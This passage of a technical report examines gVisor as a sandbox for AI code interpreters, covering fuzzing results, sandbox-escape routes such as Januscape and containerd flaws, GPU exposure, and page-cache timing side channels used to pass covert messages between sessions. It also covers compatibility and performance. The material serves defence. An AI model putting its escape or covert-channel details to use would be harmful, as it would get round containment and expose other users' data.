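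A fuzzer that only moves toward its target can get stuck, because the shortest path may be impassable. If G-Fuzz finds nothing new on the way to the target for five minutes, it switches to exploring any new code it can reach. After ten minutes without progress there, it switches back.

### G-Fuzz against syzkaller

Li and colleagues tested G-Fuzz on 50 random places in gVisor's code, 50 places that patches had changed, and 30 known bugs. They repeated each test 20 times, and each run lasted 72 hours for the known bugs and 24 hours for the other targets. They compared G-Fuzz with syzkaller and with a version of syzkaller that they had modified to use AFLGo's methods.

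| | Targets | Reached by at least one fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Random places | 50 | 26 |
| Patched places | 50 | 22 |
| Known bugs | 30 | 11 |

G-Fuzz did better than syzkaller on 58 of the 59 targets that any fuzzer reached, and better than the modified syzkaller on 53. On 32 targets it was at least twice as fast as both. The three fuzzers reached none of the other 71 targets, which included 19 bugs that the researchers had already confirmed were real. A fuzzer can evidently miss a bug in the Sentry even when given the bug's location, so a lack of crash reports is only modest evidence that the code is sound.

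The known bugs came from the public reports of syzbot, a Google system that runs syzkaller continuously, and the experiments used versions of gVisor from around 2021. Syzbot had therefore found dozens of reproducible bugs in gVisor in a period for which the tracker lists no CVEs.

G-Fuzz found seven new flaws in Ant's own version of gVisor, and Ant's developers confirmed them. Li and colleagues published little about the flaws beyond the error messages, for commercial reasons. Most of the flaws would let a hostile program crash its own sandbox, and gVisor's policy is not to assign CVE numbers to flaws of that kind. The researchers thought that one kind, a timing error between threads, might also let an attacker gain privileges.

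Two of the error messages show Go's protection working. In one, the Sentry tried to use an item just past the end of a list of 260, and Go stopped it. Two other messages are less reassuring because they come from Go's memory allocator and indicate that its records had become inconsistent. Go doesn't fully protect a program whose threads change the same data without coordination.

These flaws were in Ant's modified copy of gVisor, and some may have been in Ant's changes. If so, any provider that adapts gVisor would have reason to fuzz its own version rather than rely on tests of the public one.

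### Continuous fuzzing since then

Syzbot's developers at Google count more than 13,500 bugs reported since 2017 across all the kernels it tests (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, *Syzbot BoF*, 2025). Most of these bugs are probably in Linux. In February 2026, syzbot's website still listed gVisor among the kernels it tests.

Like CVE counts, raw syzbot totals are a poor measure of gVisor's security. In April 2024, syzkaller's public dashboard listed 315 gVisor reports as "invalid". People had dismissed 200 of them, and the system had retired the other 115 automatically. Some were test setup failures, such as a network address already in use or a test machine that lost its connection. Others were crashes that occurred when the Sentry tried to use an invalid memory address, and a report can expire without anyone finding the cause. The tracker's CVE entries don't record how people found the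 flaws, so it is unclear whether fuzzing caught any of the nine.

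## What can gVisor not protect, and is a virtual machine safer?

gVisor intercepts system calls and page faults. An attack that needs neither gets past it, and so does an attack on something outside the sandbox, such as the software that starts it. Most of these gaps also exist for virtual machines.

### Attacks that need no system call

Between system calls, the assistant's Python runs directly on a processor that other sessions also use. Processors save time by running a program's likely next instructions before it is certain they are needed. This leaves traces in the processor's caches, and a hostile program can sometimes work out another program's data by timing its own memory accesses. Spectre is the best-known family of these side-channel attacks, which leak data through timing or shared hardware instead of through a permitted interface. gVisor can't intercept the attacking code because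 it consists of arithmetic and memory reads, which don't require system calls.

gVisor leaves the defence to the host kernel and to updates from the processor's maker. Many of these measures still work with gVisor on top. gVisor's security documentation gives the example of retpoline, a way of compiling the kernel that blocks some Spectre attacks. A virtual machine doesn't solve the problem either. The same documentation points to L1TF, a processor flaw through which a program in one virtual machine could read data from another that was running on the same physical core. Providers had to keep different customers off the same core or accept the risk.

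A session can also harm other sessions on the same machine by using too much memory or processor time. gVisor relies on cgroups to prevent this, so the provider has to set the limits, which code in the sandbox can't change.

### Before the sandbox starts

On a typical server, a container manager such as containerd fetches the image, prepares the container and then calls runsc. An attacker who controls containerd could have it start a container without gVisor.

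In June 2026, Google Cloud's GKE security feed reported five flaws in containerd. One could let an image run any command on the host, because containerd didn't check the labels in the image's configuration. Another let an attacker add host directories and devices to a container. containerd processes these settings before it calls gVisor, so Google warned that GKE Sandbox gave no protection. By the same logic, a microVM started by containerd wouldn't have helped.

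The attacker needed permission to create pods, which a code interpreter's users normally don't have. But three of the five flaws were in the code that restores containers from a saved state, so a provider that uses this feature to suspend idle sessions has more reason to worry.

A poor configuration can also expose what gVisor would otherwise protect. The command `runsc do`, which the developers provide for quick tests, lets the sandbox read the host's entire file system by default, so a code interpreter built on it would let every user read the server's files. Similarly, if a database on the provider's network accepts connections from the sandbox, hostile code can attack the database without escaping the sandbox.

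### Why each user needs a separate sandbox

The containers in a Kubernetes pod share one Sentry, so they also share its memory, its records of open files and processes, and its network stack, including the loopback interface.

If two users' sessions shared a pod, only the accounts, permissions and namespaces that the Sentry implements would separate them. The filter around the Sentry restricts only the Sentry's system calls to the host, so it wouldn't protect one session from the other. The provider might not hear about flaws in this separation, because flaws confined to one sandbox get no CVE number by default.

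For a code interpreter, gVisor's advice to separate customers should mean a new sandbox for each user's session. If a provider reuses a sandbox, a hostile program from the previous session may still be running when the next user uploads a spreadsheet.

gVisor also has a monitoring feature that can report suspicious activity inside a sandbox. It may help a provider notice an attack, but it doesn't separate users who share a Sentry.

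### What the page cache gives away

Separate sandboxes on one host can still share the host's page cache, which Copy Fail also exploited. Reading a file from this cache in memory is much faster than reading it from disk, so a program can time a read to tell whether someone else has recently used the same part of the same file. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, the July 2026 study of leaks between sandboxes, showed that this works from inside gVisor.

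Linux has a system call that reports whether part of a file is in memory, but it doesn't help an attacker in gVisor, so the researchers relied only on timing. Their program read part of a file and measured the delay with the processor's cycle counter. The Sentry intercepts the read but fetches the data from the host, so data already in the host's memory still arrives faster. According to gVisor's security documentation, the developers leave many such operations to the host because a separate cache in each sandbox would waste memory.

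The basic test timed 10,000 reads of data that was not in memory and 10,000 reads of data that another sandbox had just read. The second set of reads was generally faster in ordinary Docker containers and in gVisor on both Systrap and KVM.

They then used the effect to send messages. The sender read one of two parts of a file to signal a 0 or a 1, and the receiver timed reads of both parts. In a separate test, they tried to recognise what an administrator or visitor was doing on a website run with WordPress, a publishing program, by watching which parts of its database program were in memory. Guessing among the six possible actions would be right 16.7 percent of the time.

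| | Message speed | Wrong bits | Website actions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | 478 bits per second | 0% | 99.7% |
| gVisor with KVM | 357 bits per second | 0.06% | 49.7% |
| gVisor with Systrap | 291 bits per second | 2.0% | 97.7% |

The Docker figure for WordPress is an upper bound because the researchers obtained it by using the direct system call and clearing the cache with host privileges.

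The message test matters if a provider blocks network access to keep data from leaving. A hostile package in the sales session could pass the figures to the attacker's own session on the same server. Sending 100 kilobytes at Systrap's speed would take about 45 minutes. The attacker would first have to get a session on that server, which may be difficult with a large provider.

Spying on a real user's session is harder than the WordPress result suggests. Before each action, the researchers restarted the software and cleared the cache from a container outside gVisor. A real attacker would have to force files out of the cache from inside the sandbox or wait for the system to drop them. But a busy server doesn't necessarily hide the signal. When the researchers added up to 60 background programs that constantly read files, uncached reads became far slower while recently cached ones stayed fast,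 so the two were easier to tell apart.

KVM's lower score is not a good reason to choose it. The researchers attribute the score to noise from hardware virtualization, yet the message test had fewer errors under KVM than under Systrap. The two tests used different computers and versions of gVisor, and one computer had a hard disk while the other had a solid-state drive, so their results are hard to compare. Under KVM, the method recognised two of the six actions every time and one of them never, so it may have favoured certain answers.

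For a code interpreter, the information most likely to leak is which shared files other sessions use. If all sessions start from one image, an attacker might learn that someone on the server has just loaded a rarely used statistics package. The attacker could not read the sales spreadsheet this way, because the method only detects the use of files that the attacker can also open. It doesn't show what anyone did with those files.

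The signal largely disappeared when the system bypassed the host's page cache or kept its files on a dedicated storage device instead of in ordinary host files. The experiments used virtual machines, not gVisor, but the same principle should apply to gVisor. The drawback of these countermeasures is that sessions can no longer share cached copies of the same libraries, so they use more memory or run more slowly.

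Virtual machines also leaked when they shared files through the host's cache. So a provider that switched from gVisor to microVMs because of this study might gain nothing unless it also changed its storage.

### What a GPU exposes

pandas doesn't need a graphics processor, but a provider might offer one for machine learning. This weakens gVisor's protection. Programs control an Nvidia GPU by sending `ioctl` commands to Nvidia's driver, which runs in the host kernel. The Sentry has no driver of its own. According to gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for this feature, it offers the program imitations of the driver's device files and relays the commands to the real ones.

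Hostile code may therefore be able to trigger a bug in Nvidia's driver through commands that the Sentry passes on. Google Cloud acknowledges that GKE Sandbox doesn't stop every attack on the driver, although it still protects the rest of the kernel. GKE Sandbox supports only CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing, and not the driver's graphics functions.

The GPU also runs its own code, which the Sentry can't supervise. gVisor (2023) warns that any program using a GPU has to run such code. According to the design document, gVisor won't isolate GPU programs from one another any better than the driver and hardware already do. Google therefore advises against letting several pods take turns on one GPU.

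gVisor has had a flaw that exposed other tenants' data on a shared GPU, so a provider that offers GPUs in gVisor should at least give each session its own GPU.

### The argument for virtual machines

People who prefer virtual machines stress that the processor enforces the boundary and that the guest kernel needs the hypervisor mainly for input and output. Edera, which sells microVMs, makes this case in a comparison with gVisor. Northflank, another vendor, places gVisor between containers and microVMs in *What is gVisor* and recommends microVMs for untrusted code from many customers.

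Both companies have something to sell, and Edera's description is partly misleading. Edera says the Sentry forwards a filtered version of some system calls to the host, but the Sentry actually makes new calls of its own. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measurements do support the point about the smaller interface, since Firecracker's filter allowed fewer host calls than gVisor's. Edera also concedes that neither design is inherently better.

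gVisor's developers reply that a virtual machine depends on a lot of code besides the processor. Something has to imitate the computer's devices, and part of that work often happens inside the host kernel. An imitation interrupt controller can be more complicated than a simple system call, and a bug in it is just as dangerous. gVisor imitates no hardware. The developers add that the programs that run virtual machines often have no sandbox around them. That isn't true of Firecracker, which has its own filter.

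Perot and Chen go further and claim "empirically-equivalent security". This is hard to reconcile with the project's introduction for security researchers, which calls virtual machines the gold standard.

The record behind the claim doesn't clearly show whether gVisor or a virtual machine is safer. Most of its entries are Linux bugs that a microVM for each pod would usually have contained too. The two GPU flaws favor virtual machines, which would have prevented both, and a KVM bug named Januscape favors gVisor.

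### Januscape

On 6 July 2026, Google Cloud published a notice about Januscape, a bug that could let an attacker in a virtual machine take over the physical server. The bug is in the code for nested virtualization. *Nested VMX*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that Intel's hardware supports only one level of virtualization, so KVM has to emulate the second.

KVM keeps shadow page tables, which translate the innermost virtual machine's addresses directly into host addresses. It reuses existing tables where it can. Before the fix, KVM checked that a table belonged to the right piece of memory but not that it had the right role. As a result, KVM could use memory it had already freed. The fix added one line of code, according to the University of Michigan's security alert *Januscape Linux flaw*.

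To exploit the Januscape vulnerability, an attacker needs root in the virtual machine, or another way to control its kernel, and a host that allows nested virtualization (Arnold, 2026, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*). Public attack code could crash the host, and there were reports of a version that took it over. Google saw no sign of attacks on its customers.

In a code interpreter built on microVMs, a hostile program may already have root, or could gain it through a bug such as Copy Fail. It could then use Januscape only if the provider had left nested virtualization enabled for the microVMs. Five years earlier, Wilhelm (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, had pointed out that KVM enables this feature by default, which exposes it to hostile virtual machines unless someone turns it off.

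Januscape shows that code can break through a hardware-enforced boundary in a single step. Google patched another possible escape in the same part of KVM in August 2026. But Januscape is weaker evidence for gVisor than its "defended" label suggests. Arnold notes that ordinary containers without special privileges can't use the bug either, because they can't start virtual machines.

### Does Januscape affect gVisor's KVM platform?

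gVisor's record doesn't distinguish between platforms, but the question matters because the KVM platform runs the sandbox in guest mode. The assistant's Python should not be able to use Januscape directly. It runs in ring 3 of the guest, where a program can neither change page tables nor use the processor's virtualization instructions. Being root in the sandbox makes no difference, since that status exists only in the Sentry's records.

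An attacker who had taken over the Sentry would be in a better position because they would control the guest's ring 0 and page tables. The Sentry also has `/dev/kvm` open on this platform, and Arnold warns that access to this device can be enough to exploit the bug on a host. The attack would still depend on whether the guest could use nested virtualization and on what the Sentry's filter allowed. So on an unpatched server, the KVM platform may give an attacker a second step towards escape that isn't available with Systrap, which doesn't need `/dev/kvm`.

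A possible first step also existed for a time in 2026. CVE-2026-95702 let ordinary code take over the Sentry on any platform, and it was not fixed until 31 August, eight weeks after Google's notice about Januscape. It became public only in October, so an attacker would have had to discover it independently.

For code that needs no GPU, the evidence doesn't show a large difference in safety between gVisor and a well-configured microVM. The microVM is probably slightly safer if nested virtualization is off, because its interface to the host is smaller.

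### gVisor inside a virtual machine

A provider can also run gVisor inside a virtual machine. Code that escapes from gVisor would then control the virtual machine, but it would still need a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the physical server.

This combination would have made Januscape much harder to use. The attack starts from root in the virtual machine, and hostile Python would have had to break through both layers of gVisor to get there. With Systrap, the provider can also leave nested virtualization off, which isn't possible with microVMs or gVisor's KVM platform.

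How well this protects users from each other depends on how many share the virtual machine. If hundreds of sessions run in one, as may be the case with ChatGPT, an escape from gVisor could expose all of them. A provider could instead give each business customer its own virtual machine and run each of that customer's users in a separate gVisor sandbox inside it, so that an escape would expose only that customer's data. A separate virtual machine for every session would protect users best, but it would use the extra memory that gVisor saves.

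gVisor can't protect a rented virtual machine from the cloud company's other customers. In July, Google warned that Januscape potentially exposed any x86 virtual machine on an Intel server that supported nested virtualization, even if that machine didn't use the feature. An attacker could take over the server from a neighbouring virtual machine, without ever coming near the sandbox. Google repaired its own servers while they were running, so its customers had nothing to do. Companies with their own servers had to wait longer. On 11 July, fixes for all the Ubuntu versions in Arnold's notice were still pending, and Arnold suggested switching off nested virtualization in the meantime.

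## Which programs break or behave differently inside gVisor?

Most programs run in gVisor without changes, including nearly everything a data-analysis session needs. The exceptions arise because the Sentry is a separate kernel. A sandboxed program can use a feature only if gVisor's developers have written their own version of it, even if the host already has that feature.

| Kind of difference | What the program notices | Example |
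|---|---|---|
| Missing system call | An error such as "function not implemented" | `copy_file_range` |
| Call that behaves differently | Odd behaviour, often without an error | `poll` |
| Missing file in `/proc` or `/sys` | "No such file or directory" | `/proc/sys/fs/pipe-max-size` |
| Different timing | Failures that come and go | Parallel Gradle builds |
| Feature left out on purpose | A refusal, or invented data | Loading a kernel module |

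### Missing system calls

gVisor's table of system calls for ARM processors counts 250 of 294 as fully or partly implemented. An older version of gVisor's table for x86 processors counts 274 of 350, although a few of the missing 76 are calls that Linux doesn't implement either.

These counts are a poor guide to how many programs work in gVisor. According to gVisor's compatibility page, most of the missing calls are alternatives to calls that the Sentry does have. For example, io_uring is off by default and supports only basic input and output when a provider turns it on. Most language runtimes check whether io_uring is available and use ordinary calls if it isn't, so their users don't notice a difference.

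The call `copy_file_range` shows how much depends on the program. It copies data from one file to another inside the kernel, without passing the data through the program. Programs prepare for its absence in different ways:

- Rust's standard library, whose source is on codebrowser.dev, tries `copy_file_range` and two similar calls, then falls back to plain reading and writing.
- Go's standard library uses the call only on Linux 5.3 or later. gVisor reports version 4.19, so Go never tries it there.
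- Python's `shutil.copyfile` uses another call, `sendfile`, which gVisor supports.

The standard C library used to provide a fallback when the kernel lacked the `copy_file_range` call, but its developers removed it in version 2.30, according to Arch Linux's *copy_file_range* man page. A program that makes the call directly and doesn't handle failure now gets the error.

Syncthing, a program that keeps folders identical across computers, failed 16 subtests under gVisor with the error "function not implemented" because gVisor lacked a system call. Tan and colleagues found this during a large comparison of gVisor and runc at Tencent, and they wrote the missing call for x86 and ARM. The public version of gVisor may still lack it, because gVisor's ARM table lists it as unimplemented and the engineers don't include it among the merged changes they name.

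### Calls that behave differently

A system call that works incorrectly can be harder to diagnose than a missing one. Tencent's engineers traced unusually high processor use on a cluster to tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open and that AI agents often use to run commands. In every agent's container, tmux was using 96.6 percent of a processor core, compared with almost nothing under runc.

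The cause was gVisor's handling of `poll`, the call a program uses to wait for activity on a list of open files. For each file, the program lists the kinds of activity to wait for in a field named `events`, and the kernel reports the result in a separate field, `revents`. Linux never changes `events`, but gVisor added two flags to it and then copied the whole record back to the program. The altered field stopped libevent, the library tmux uses to call `poll`, from removing closed files from its list. Every later `poll` returned at once with an error about a closed file, and tmux immediately called it again.

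gVisor now copies back only `revents`, and tmux's idle use has fallen to zero. In a session limited to four cores, the bug would have taken about a quarter of the user's computing power.

Tan and colleagues also corrected several faults in pseudo-terminals, the software terminals used by tmux and by the terminal window in Jupyter, a notebook program for Python. One fault let keypresses such as Ctrl-C interrupt programs that had turned that behaviour off. Another meant that closing a terminal didn't send the usual hang-up signal to the programs running in it.

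Other calls succeed but do less than on Linux. NumPy uses `madvise` to request larger memory pages for big arrays. The Sentry ignores most such advice, which can slow programs somewhat but doesn't change their results. `getrusage` doesn't report peak memory, so a script that measures its own peak use will probably print zero, which a model could easily misread. File-change notifications cover only changes made inside the sandbox, so a program watching the session's folder won't be notified if the provider places an uploaded spreadsheet there from the host.

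A more serious difference is that gVisor can't enforce memory limits between processes in the same sandbox, so the provider has to limit the whole sandbox from the host. On plain Linux, a container that runs out of memory usually loses one process. When pncnmnp used up a ChatGPT session's memory, the entire sandbox crashed and its files disappeared, probably because the host could only stop the sandbox as a unit. A user whose pandas `merge` produces far too many rows could therefore lose the uploaded files as well as the running script.

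### Missing files in `/proc` and `/sys`

Linux presents much of its information as files in `/proc` and `/sys`. Each of these files is missing from gVisor until someone adds it to the Sentry. Tan and colleagues found several gaps by running real projects. One was `/proc/sys/fs/pipe-max-size`, which gives the maximum size of a pipe's buffer. The Python library wurlitzer, which shows the output of C code in Jupyter notebooks, reads this file.

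When a file is missing in gVisor, some programs stop with an error, while others continue in a way their developers rarely tested. The fix is usually easy, since a fixed value or an empty directory is often enough. Tencent's engineers have added `pipe-max-size`, two directories of device numbers and a few other entries to the public version of gVisor.

Some files contain invented values, such as the processor's cache size. In `/proc/meminfo`, the total is correct if runsc has passed on the container's limit, but the Sentry arbitrarily reports half of file memory as "active" and half as "inactive".

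### When slower calls expose a race

A script with a race, a bug that appears only when two things happen in an unlucky order, can fail more often in gVisor. For example, a script might start four worker processes that each check whether a folder named `cache` exists and create it if not. If two workers check before either has created the folder, the second one to try creating it gets an error. Both calls take longer in gVisor, which leaves more time between the check and the creation for this to happen. The bug is in the script, though, and `os.makedirs("cache", exist_ok=True)` fixes it.

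Tan and colleagues found a larger version of this in the Android app of the email program Thunderbird. A single command made Gradle, the app's build tool, delete old results and run the tests, with up to eight workers. Gradle could therefore try to delete the build folder of one part of the project while that part was still writing to it. The command often failed under gVisor with the message "Unable to delete directory", but it also failed in five of seven runs under runc. Running the two steps separately solved the problem.

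The engineers conclude that gVisor's slower calls made the race more frequent. That is plausible, but they give no failure rate for gVisor, and with only seven runs, the true failure rate under runc could be anywhere from about 30 to 95 percent.

Timing differences cause milder problems. Sleep durations vary more under gVisor, and the CPU-time clock is less precise, so tests that depend on exact timing may fail.

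### Features left out on purpose

gVisor refuses requests that make no sense in a sandbox, such as loading a kernel module, adding swap space or replacing the running kernel. Even root gets an error. A program also can't mount a disk with a common Linux file system such as ext4, although the provider can mount it on the host and pass the files in. The sandbox can't run virtual machines with KVM, whichever platform gVisor itself uses. gVisor supports iptables, Linux's older firewall system, only to the extent that Docker needs it. Raw sockets stay off unless the provider enables them, which affects packet sniffers and some network tests but not ordinary downloads.

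FUSE lets an ordinary program provide a file system, for example to make cloud storage look like a folder. gVisor's compatibility page doesn't list it among the known gaps. The Sentry prints made-up boot messages, so the line `Setting up FUSE...` in the ones pncnmnp obtained from ChatGPT is only weak evidence of support.

Debuggers should mostly work, because the Sentry's version of `ptrace`, the system call they depend on, lacks only two options. Profilers that read the processor's performance counters fail with the error "no such device". Python's built-in profiler is unaffected because it needs only a clock.

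### What this means for common packages

gVisor's list of tested applications has 21 entries. It marks 19 as compatible, including Claude Code, the database PostgreSQL and Ollama, which runs language models locally. Running Docker inside gVisor works only with restrictions, and support for systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems, is experimental. pandas, NumPy, PyTorch and Jupyter are not on the list, and neither is any browser. The evidence for them is indirect. gVisor's developers run Python's own regression tests on each release, and many of Tencent's cases were Python projects.

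| Package | What to watch for in gVisor |
|---|---|
| pandas | Running out of memory may end the whole session |
| NumPy | Too many threads, and ignored requests for large memory pages |
| PyTorch (machine learning) | Too many threads; graphics processors only from Nvidia, plus Google's TPUs |
| Jupyter | Terminal faults and missing output on releases without Tencent's fixes |
| Headless browsers (browsers without a window, which scripts control) | No published test, and limited access to graphics hardware |

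Headless browsers will probably run. In September 2026, gVisor's blog showed GNOME, a complete Linux desktop, running in a sandbox, and an April post there described a setup in which agents browse the web from inside gVisor. But a browser relies on the kernel much more heavily than pandas does, so a provider should test the exact version it plans to offer.

`pip install` can fail to find the package site when a code interpreter runs in Docker on a user-defined network. Docker sets the container to look up internet names at 127.0.0.11, a loopback address. gVisor's sandbox has its own loopback interface, so the request presumably never reaches Docker's name server. gVisor's FAQ warns that Docker's `--dns` option doesn't help and recommends giving the container its own `/etc/resolv.conf`, the file that specifies which name server to use. Kubernetes doesn't have this problem.

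### Tencent's 74,379 paired runs

The best evidence on compatibility comes from the Tencent comparison. Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 cases under both runc and gVisor, using ten datasets of programming tasks on which Tencent trains and tests AI agents. Most of the datasets follow SWE-bench, which pairs real bugs from open-source projects with tests that show whether a fix works. SWE-smith, which makes up just over half of the cases, instead uses bugs that its creators inserted automatically into real projects. The original SWE-bench draws on Python projects such as Matplotlib and scikit-learn, which data analysts use. The runs presumably used solutions known to be correct, since every case in two of the datasets passed under runc.

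The last column, calculated from the percentages, shows how many more or fewer cases passed under gVisor than under runc after the engineers made their fixes.

| Dataset | Cases | runc | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes | Difference in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% | −2 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% | +49 |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% | −65 |
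| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 93.00% | 92.67% | 93.00% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Not Verified | 1,794 | 97.94% | 97.94% | 97.94% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 90.15% | 90.97% | 90.97% | +6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 100.00% | 0 |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% | +37 |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% | +94 |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% | −23 |
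| Total | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% | +96 |

The fixes recovered nearly 1,300 cases, more than 90 percent of them in SWE-smith and Multi-SWE-RL. Many of the failures came from a few projects, including Syncthing and the Python concurrency library Trio, so one fix could resolve hundreds of cases. Tencent has contributed more than ten fixes to the public version of gVisor.

The engineers used AI coding agents to read the logs and source code of thousands of cases whose results differed, and reviewed more than 100 representative ones in depth. They conclude that most apparent compatibility problems are not caused by gVisor, noting that about 13 percent of cases fail under runc too, so most failures seen in gVisor have another cause. This doesn't show the same for cases that fail only in gVisor, and the engineers don't report how many of those had each cause. They report that gVisor's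 compatibility problems affected about 1.7 percent of all cases before the fixes.

### Equal totals, different failures

After the fixes, gVisor passed slightly more cases than runc overall, but some programs that work under runc may still fail under gVisor. For example, if 100 programs are tested in both and a different ten fail in each, both score 90 percent, even though moving from runc to gVisor breaks ten programs.

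In Tencent's total, gVisor's gains on some datasets offset its losses on others. It passed about 90 fewer cases than runc across three datasets and about 186 more across four. Gains and losses can also cancel out within a dataset, so even with identical scores on SWE-bench Not Verified, different cases could have passed under each runtime. A better measure would separately count the cases that passed only under runc and those that passed only under gVisor, but the engineers don't publish those numbers.

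Any lead for gVisor is also odd, because a sandbox with fewer features than Linux has few ways to make a correct program pass more tests. Chance probably explains most of the lead. The engineers retried cases in their main datasets to rule out one-off failures, but they concentrated on cases that failed only under gVisor. If they also retried mostly those cases, the retries would have raised gVisor's score more than runc's.

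Terminal-Bench 2 is the most like an agent's work at a command line of the three datasets where gVisor remained behind. Two of its 89 tasks still failed, and the engineers don't identify them. The gap in Multi-SWE-RL is larger than it looks. Only about 28 percent of its cases pass even under runc, mainly because Tencent is still adapting its test system to them. Cases that fail under both runtimes for that reason can't reveal a problem in gVisor, although the engineers argue that the unfinished work affects both equally. Roughly 1,950 cases passed under runc, and about 3.3 percent fewer passed under gVisor.

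The result is still reassuring for ordinary Python. All 500 cases in SWE-bench Verified passed, and the shortfall in SWE-smith, the largest dataset, was well under a tenth of a percentage point. The test didn't cover GPUs.

### 56 visible processors, about four usable

In ChatGPT's sandbox, the commands `nproc` and `free` reported 56 processors and 4 GiB of memory. Only the memory figure matched a real limit. pncnmnp tested the processor count with a program that gives every thread the same fixed amount of arithmetic. With 56 real processors, 56 threads would take about as long as one.

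| Threads | Time | Processors' worth of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 s | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.94 s | 3.9 |
| 8 | 2.02 s | 3.6 |
| 56 | 14.82 s | 3.5 |

The Sentry reports the number of processors it was given at startup or, if it was given none, the number it can see on its machine. The mismatch arises because the limit on processor time is probably set separately, by a cgroup on the host. Ordinary containers with such a limit have the same problem, because Linux also shows them all the machine's processors. Python's `os.sched_getaffinity` returns the processors that a process may use, but the underlying call is only a placeholder in gVisor, so programs can't rely on it to find the limit either.

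Numerical libraries use the number of visible processors to decide how many threads to start. For large matrix multiplications, NumPy uses a library that normally starts one thread per processor, and PyTorch does much the same without a GPU. In this sandbox, they could start dozens of threads that share four processors' worth of time.

A standard cgroup limit of four processors allows 400 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds. If 56 threads run at once, they use that up in about 7 milliseconds, and Linux then pauses them all until the next period. In the test above, this reduced total speed by only about a tenth, because the threads were independent. Threads in a matrix calculation often have to wait for one another, and some spin while they wait, using up the allowance without doing any work. Yhinner's LightGBM test ran more than five times slower with one thread too many,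 even on plain Linux.

Python's `multiprocessing` module can add a memory problem because its worker pools also start one process per visible processor by default. The session could use roughly 3.5 GB, or about 63 MB for each of 56 workers, which leaves little or nothing for data once a worker has loaded pandas.

A provider can prevent most of this by starting the Sentry with a realistic processor count, or by setting environment variables such as `OMP_NUM_THREADS=4` in every session. The assistant can also set a limit in its own code, with `torch.set_num_threads(4)` in PyTorch or `Pool(4)` in `multiprocessing`.

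### Telling a gVisor bug from a flaky program

A single failed run in gVisor is weak evidence that gVisor caused the failure. In one of Tencent's cases, a test of Jekyll, a program that builds websites, failed under gVisor and passed under runc. Because of a mistake in the test, it didn't load a plug-in it needed, but it passed whenever an earlier test had already loaded the plug-in. The test framework runs tests in random order, so the test failed about a third of the time in any environment.

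A test that fails a third of the time under both runc and gVisor has a 22 percent chance (2/3 × 1/3) of passing under runc and failing under gVisor when run once under each, and the same chance of the reverse. Repeating the runs helps, because the test has a 13 percent chance of passing five times in a row but less than a 2 percent chance of passing ten times in a row.

The date of the gVisor release matters too, because the provider's version may lack an existing fix for the bug. A developer explained in *Questions about releases/versioning*, a thread on the project's mailing list, that each release is a snapshot of the main code on a given day.

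Tan and colleagues recommend the following order, to which the repeated runs in the first step are an addition:

1. Run the same command under runc, with the same image and settings, ideally ten times or more.
2. If it ever fails there, look first for a flaky test, a race or a problem in the environment, such as a blocked download.
3. If it fails only under gVisor, look for an obvious gap: a system call that returns "function not implemented", or a missing file in `/proc` or `/sys`.
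4. If nothing is missing, compare the logs and the system calls from both runs. A call that returns different results for the same request suggests a gVisor bug. A failure that depends on the order of events suggests a race.
5. Once a gVisor bug is confirmed, find the responsible code, reduce the failure to the smallest program that still shows it, and add that program to gVisor's regression tests along with the fix.

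## What does reading and writing files cost?

Reading one large spreadsheet takes only a little longer in gVisor than in an ordinary container. Opening thousands of small files, which Python does whenever it imports pandas, used to take far longer because the Sentry had to go through the Gofer for each one. gVisor's developers have since removed most of this work, so benchmarks from before 2023 make file access look much slower than it is now.

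When Python imports pandas, the first file it runs in many container images is `/usr/local/lib/python3.12/site-packages/pandas/__init__.py`. To open it, a kernel has to look up seven names, from `usr` to `__init__.py`.

### 9P: one request for every name

In gVisor's early versions, the Sentry's filter blocked every host call that opens a file. The Sentry sent its requests to the Gofer instead, using a modified form of 9P, a file-sharing protocol from the Plan 9 operating system. *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (Ranjan, 2023) explains that Google designed the Gofer for its internal remote file systems because it didn't want to trust the Sentry with their credentials. runsc kept this design even though its files are normally on the same machine.

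The Sentry sent a separate request for each name in a path, according to Ranjan and Voznika's *Improved gVisor file system performance for GKE, Cloud Run, App Engine* (2023). Opening the pandas file therefore takes at least eight round trips, seven for lookups and one for the open request. On each trip, the host kernel has to switch to a Gofer thread and then back to the Sentry, so a single `open` in Python causes at least 16 process switches.

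The Gofer then gives the Sentry a file descriptor, the number a process uses to refer to an open file. After that, the Sentry reads the file itself, with one host call per read and no switch to the Gofer. The Sentry caches names it has looked up but mostly leaves file contents in the host's page cache.

Under this design, an attacker who took over the Sentry could ask the Gofer for any file in the container, but could not make the host kernel open a file directly.

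### LISAFS: the whole path at once

*LISAFS project* (Ranjan, 2021) announced a replacement for 9P in November 2021. The replacement became the default in August 2022, and the developers deprecated 9P that December.

LISAFS lets the Sentry send a whole path in one request. The developers also rewrote the Sentry's file-system code to use this, so finding the pandas file now takes one round trip and opening it takes another. That makes four process switches instead of 16. A symbolic link adds more switches, because the Gofer stops at the link and the Sentry has to read it and start again from its target.

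Each round trip also has somewhat less overhead, because the two processes can exchange messages through shared memory instead of copying them through a socket. The host kernel still has to switch between the processes, which gVisor's *LInux SAndbox FileSystem (LISAFS) Protocol* (2025) identifies as overhead on every request.

The protocol is designed for the possibility that an attacker may control the Sentry. It identifies each file by a number that the Gofer has already matched to a file. If the Gofer had to follow the path again for each operation, an attacker could replace a folder with a symbolic link between operations and lead the Gofer out of the container. A compromised Sentry could also change a message in shared memory while the Gofer is reading it, so the Gofer's code has to guard against that.

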